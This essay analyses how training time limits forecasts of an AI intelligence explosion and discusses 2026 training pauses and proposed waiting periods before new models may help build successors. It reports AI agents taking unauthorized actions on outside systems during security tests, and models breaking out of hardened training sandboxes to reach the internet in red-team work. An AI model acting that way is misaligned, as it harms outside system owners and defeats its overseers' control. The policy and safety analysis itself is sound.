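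The starting run in Forethought's spreadsheet may already be too large to shorten this way. Completing 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days would take about 29 million H100s at 40% utilization, or 19 times the capacity of the largest known site. By the same formulas, the shortest efficient run of that size on H100s would last about 200 days, so even the first 100-day run would waste some computing capacity. But these formulas assume conservative batch sizes and old chips. Epoch AI's calculation, which assumes batch sizes grow faster, implies that the same run could finish efficiently in a little over two weeks. So the assumption is safe for the first one or two halvings of today's runs, but much less certain for the long series of halvings that a singularity requires.

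In RL, cheaper tokens shorten a run only if the slowest rollouts also finish sooner.

### Training time in the AI Futures Project's models

The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, estimates the speed of an SIE differently. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) define a series of milestones, estimate how long human researchers would need to get from each to the next with the same chips, and divide that time by how much AI speeds up the research. Lifland gives a rough example in the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). If humans would need three years and AI makes research five times as fast, the step takes three fifths of a year.

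The forecast starts with a superhuman coder in March 2027 and assumes no increase in training compute.

| Step | Human-only time (median) | AI speedup, from start to end of step | Forecast time (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none | 5× to 25× | 3.6 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25× to 250× | 3.6 months |
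| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence in every field | 95 years | 250× to 2,000× | 2 months |

The forecast has no separate term for training time. Kokotajlo and Lifland say that developers can apply improved algorithms "almost immediately" to train better AIs, whereas new chip designs take a long time to manufacture at scale. They describe a company that uses most of its compute for one large ongoing run and adds ideas to it after testing them at smaller scales. This is closer to Forethought's continuous retraining than to starting a new run for each milestone.

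If each milestone needed a new three-month training run, the first two steps would each leave less than three weeks for everything else, and the last would be too short to fit the run. Adding three months to each step would extend the median forecast from about 13 months to about 22. That is an upper estimate for one run per step, because research and training can overlap. A milestone that took several model generations to reach could add more time.

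The forecast does account for some waiting through its multipliers. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that superhuman coders would write code about 100 times as fast but speed up research overall only fivefold, partly because researchers would still have to wait for experiments. This treats waiting as a proportional slowdown, so the time lost to it shrinks as the multiplier rises. At a 250-fold speedup, a year of human research would take a day and a half. But a three-month training run would take three months at any multiplier unless the research also shortened it.

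Kokotajlo and Lifland reply to arguments based on Amdahl's law. They argue that even if half of researchers' time went on implementing experiments and AI did nothing to speed that up, research could still go more than twice as fast, provided that AI chose much better experiments. Better choices can indeed make up for slow steps. In training, though, they would let a company get more from each run, but it would still complete runs at the same rate.

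Critics have raised bottlenecks of this kind for years. In *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, Steve Newman noted that Davidson had listed the need to rerun multi-month training as a reason the step from human-level AI to superintelligence could take longer than a year. Newman later wrote *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, but agreed in the comments that its argument rested mainly on a misunderstanding of the forecast's milestones, though he still doubted the human-only estimates. His concession does not settle the retraining objection, because an AI that is superhuman at every research task could still have to wait for a training run to finish.

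The project replaced this forecast in December 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) adds growth in computing power, limits on experiment compute, and separate terms for coding and research taste (skill in choosing and interpreting experiments). Its overview still includes no stage in which progress waits for a new AI model to finish training. The new forecast's median time from superhuman coders to superintelligence is longer than the old one's, mainly because it estimates research taste differently.

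According to AXRP, Lifland also found an error in the project's earlier timelines model, which covered progress before the superhuman coder. That model left out diminishing returns by assuming that AI that doubled the speed of research would double the rate of software progress indefinitely. In the new model, even unlimited coding labor speeds up software research only about 15-fold, because the developer's compute for experiments and taste in choosing them are still limited.

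Lifland describes the new model's condition for an SIE with two numbers, M and β. Each order of magnitude of software efficiency gives the developer M orders of magnitude more research effort and takes β orders of magnitude of cumulative research to achieve. Progress accelerates if M is greater than β. Forethought's median of five doublings corresponds to M = 1 and β = 0.8. Retraining changes neither number, so as long as runs can keep shortening, it affects how fast progress accelerates but not whether it does.

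In the new model's median case, M is too low to produce a singularity if only research taste improves, even with instantaneous training. Each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed would take 20% longer than the one before. Successive doublings get faster in 38% of simulations. In 17% of simulations, each doubling takes at most 70% as long as the last, which is at least as aggressive as the old forecast. These figures leave out better coding and additional chips, both of which would speed up progress in practice.

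Disagreement about r affects these forecasts more than retraining does. Kokotajlo and Lifland calculate that their 2025 forecast implies an r of about 4, compared with 1.2 in Davidson's work at the time. They also report an argument by Erdil and Matthew Barnett that r is probably near or below 1, given the need for experiment compute and data. With an r of 4, the pace of progress doubles after every 1.3 doublings of software, or every 2.7 with retraining. With an r of 1.2, those figures are 6 and 12. If r is below 1, progress slows down however quickly the developer can train.

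## Deliberate delays and proposed waiting periods

By late 2026, some of the time between model generations was deliberate. Anthropic and OpenAI had each stopped part of their training to improve safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wanted the law to require a waiting period before a new model could help build its successors.

### Pauses and delays in 2026

The summer pauses followed incidents in which the companies' AI agents took unauthorized actions on outside computer systems during security tests.

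| Company | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | RL in higher-risk environments, on unreleased models | Several weeks in the summer, longer for some environments |
| OpenAI | RL on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, disclosed on August 18 |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | No end date as of August 18 |
| OpenAI | Frontier training | 11 days in September |
| Anthropic | The start of pretraining for its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |

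Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* summarizes a blog post in which Anthropic described its pauses. Most of the RL had resumed by the time of the post, but some high-risk environments remained paused pending manual review or better monitoring. Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and given pretraining researchers security tasks. These reassignments probably also slowed preparations for the next model.

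OpenAI continued smaller RL runs while its largest was on hold, to test its safeguards and gather evidence that its models were aligned, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The pause lasted two weeks, about a tenth of the 133 days between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. It may have delayed Astra by less than two weeks, since other work could continue.

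Some of the new safeguards also slow training already under way. OpenAI now monitors all RL with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored. With no extra chips, generating the same rollouts would take up to 20% longer. OpenAI also expects staff to pause a run if they can't rule out a serious security breach within 30 minutes of a top-priority alert.

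Before restarting frontier training after the September pause, OpenAI rebuilt the isolated environments in which its models train. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company used its strongest models to attack these environments. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet.

Anthropic's pretraining delay, by contrast, was not a response to an incident. The company mainly wanted time to secure its model weights and improve its alignment work, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). During the delay it found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January (*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, The Straits Times, 2026).

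A six-week delay is about an eighth of the 11 months between Claude 4 and Claude Mythos Preview. But a training run that starts later can use better methods. If training methods become 3 times as efficient each year, six weeks of research makes them about 13% more efficient, and a 90-day run could reach the same result 11 days sooner. If they become 10 times as efficient each year, the run would be 21 days shorter. The finished model would arrive three to four and a half weeks late instead of six.

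The effect on overall AI progress may be even smaller. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that delaying one pretraining run by six weeks while research continues postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2–3 days. He thinks the model behind this figure slightly underestimates the effect.

### What the speed limit would bar

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a possible US law with five elements, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. The limit is meant to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. Amodei thinks AI may soon be capable of this. He doesn't propose to ban using AI to write code and filter data, which developers already do.

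Under the proposal, which Lifland quotes, a developer would have to wait before using a significantly more capable frontier model to improve the capabilities of later frontier models. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could increase it substantially. Anthropic is trying a shorter wait. For the first 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable.

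Neither rule stops training. Human researchers can keep working with help from older models, and the developer can start its next pretraining run during the wait as long as the new model isn't used in it. The wording also does not rule out using the new model for safety research or selling it. But Anthropic's promise applies only to Anthropic, so a customer could use a new Claude model for AI research as soon as it is released.

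It is less clear whether a developer could train the next model on text that the new one has written, or have the new model grade rollouts. Both seem to count as using the new model to enhance a future model's capabilities, so Amodei's legal version would bar them. Anthropic's trial refers to "research", which could be narrower.

A few weeks before Amodei's essay, annawang (2026) proposed a stricter design in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*. It would bar all internal use of a new model except safety testing, for 10 days at first and possibly up to 90 later. The developer could keep training the model during the delay. annawang decided against also blocking the next round of training, partly because algorithmic improvements would accumulate during the wait and produce a bigger jump once training resumed.

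### How many generations would fit in a year

The simplest calculation assumes that training and waiting can't overlap, and that nothing else takes time:

generations per year = 365 ÷ (days of training + days of waiting)

With a 90-day run and a 75-day wait, the middle of Amodei's range, a developer could complete 365 ÷ 165, or about 2.2, consecutive runs per year. With Anthropic's 14-day wait, it could complete about 3.5.

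| Length of run | No wait | 14-day wait | 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| 42 days | 8.7 | 6.5 | 3.1 |
| 10 days | 36.5 | 15.2 | 4.3 |

A fixed wait matters more as training gets shorter. The 75-day wait cuts the number of generations by 45% when a run takes 90 days, and by 88% when it takes 10 days. Even if training were instantaneous, the wait would limit developers to about five generations a year.

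At the 2026 pace, the 75-day wait would hardly limit the number of generations. Google and Anthropic have been producing a new generation about every 11 months (1.1 a year). Only OpenAI's latest gap of 4.4 months (2.7 a year) was shorter than the 165 days in the calculation.

The real limit is also looser than it appears in the table, because the developer continues its research during the wait, using a model up to 75 days older than its newest. The resulting slowdown depends on how quickly models are improving as researchers. Suppose each year's new models double the speed of research. A 75-day lag then makes research 13% slower than it would be with the newest model, and a 14-day lag makes it 3% slower. If research speed were doubling every month, the same lags would make it 82% and 28% slower. The wait therefore has little effect on gradual progress but a large effect on an SIE, which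 fits Amodei's description of it as a control rod, a device that slows a nuclear reaction.

Like a fixed minimum cycle, a strictly enforced wait would rule out a finite-time singularity, but only if it covers every improvement. Otherwise, a developer could spread a big advance over many models, none "significantly" more capable than the one before. annawang's design closes this loophole by comparing each new model with the last one to complete its wait, so small gains add up until they trigger a new wait.

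### Whether the wait is long enough

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks Anthropic's trial is far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations separate today's Claude from one that Anthropic could no longer stop. Six waits of 14 days add up to

6 × 14 = 84 days

He calls his assumptions optimistic because six generations may be too many and the calculation leaves out any progress made during the waits. Under the same assumptions, six waits of 75 days would add 450 days, or about 15 months.

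Simulations that let research continue during the waits produce smaller delays. Lifland applied the waits to every improvement in a model, starting in January 2027. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) looks further ahead, to superintelligence.

| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do all AI research | 2 weeks | About 2 months (60–90 days) |
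| AI can do nearly all white-collar work | 4 weeks | 3.5–5 months (60–90 days) |
| Superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days (60 days) |

The delays to superintelligence are two to three times the length of a single wait. They are much shorter than the sum of many waits because, as Gould and Bostock explain, research continues with a model that is only slightly behind. Later milestones are delayed more than earlier ones, as expected if a lag sets research back more when progress is faster.

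Both analyses use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The model's overview leaves out time spent waiting for training runs, so it is a poor guide to how a waiting period would interact with a three-month run. Lifland also stresses that his estimates are medians of very wide distributions.

In an earlier essay, in September, Amodei argued that an extra year or two before critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that the proposed wait would not add that much time. Amodei could reply that his 60 to 90 days is a starting point and that Anthropic may also lengthen its trial. The AI Futures Project has suggested allowing AI research only with models trained at least nine months earlier. If that nine-month wait couldn't overlap with a 90-day training run, developers could complete only one generation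 of models a year.

Lifland is less dismissive of the 14-day trial than Häggström. He considers its effect "non-negligible" if Anthropic continues it throughout an SIE, and he sees value in practicing the technique. He estimates that the trial would have a considerably larger effect than the six-week pretraining delay, which happens only once.

### Competitors and other countries

Any developer that waits alone risks falling behind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses game theory to describe the problem, in which each company may prefer that everyone slow down, yet still do better by continuing whatever the others do. Amodei wrote that six weeks is a "very substantial" delay when the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The wait he wants for all developers is four to six times as long as his company's.

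How much a waiting period slows progress depends on how much the newest model would have helped. The Straits Times reports a METR finding, published in November, that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Losing all of that help would cut the pace by almost half, but a wait removes only the newest model's advantage over the previous one, so the slowdown should be much smaller.

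Häggström objects to making the longer wait conditional on competitors. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do. Amodei rejects the premise. He believes that AI can be built safely, that authoritarian states must not build it first, and that careful companies can pull others toward better practices. He also thinks a company that gave up its lead would lose some of this influence.

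A US law would solve the problem between American companies, but it wouldn't bind Chinese ones. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the US lead over China is much shorter than that. He therefore wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international agreement. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the race.

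Amodei also favors coordination with China, alongside strict export controls on chips, but he considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei answers the China objection by arguing that the US has other ways to slow China down and a big enough lead to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz criticizes much of Amodei's essay but agrees with him on this point.

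That answer works better for a short wait than a long one, because Gould and Bostock's 126 days might fit within the US lead but the years Lifland has in mind would not. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much time safety research needs, and imposing a waiting period can't settle that question.

### Checking compliance

Outsiders can see when a company releases a model, but not when it starts using one internally. annawang proposes that the developer send an auditor a hash of each new model, a short fingerprint computed from its exact weights. The waiting period starts on the day the developer files the hash, so it has a definite start date even when training has no clear end, as in a long RL run that produces several releases.

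A hash identifies a model but doesn't show how people use it. Under Amodei's rule, an inspector would have to judge whether an engineer who used the new model to fix some code was improving a future model or only maintaining a product. Barring everything except safety testing, as annawang suggests, would be easier to check but would cost the company more. Amodei's proposed law would also require companies to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, which would help in checking compliance with either rule.

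OpenAI favors safety conditions over a waiting period of fixed length. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman want AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes, and to put safeguards in place before each increase in capability. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier RL run. The delay under such a rule could range from none, if the documentation was ready, to years, if the safeguards weren't good enough.

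It also requires someone to decide what is good enough. Lifland thinks contested judgments like this are unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment, and would rather cap the compute that companies spend on AI research. A waiting period avoids part of the problem because an auditor can count days without deciding whether a model is safe.
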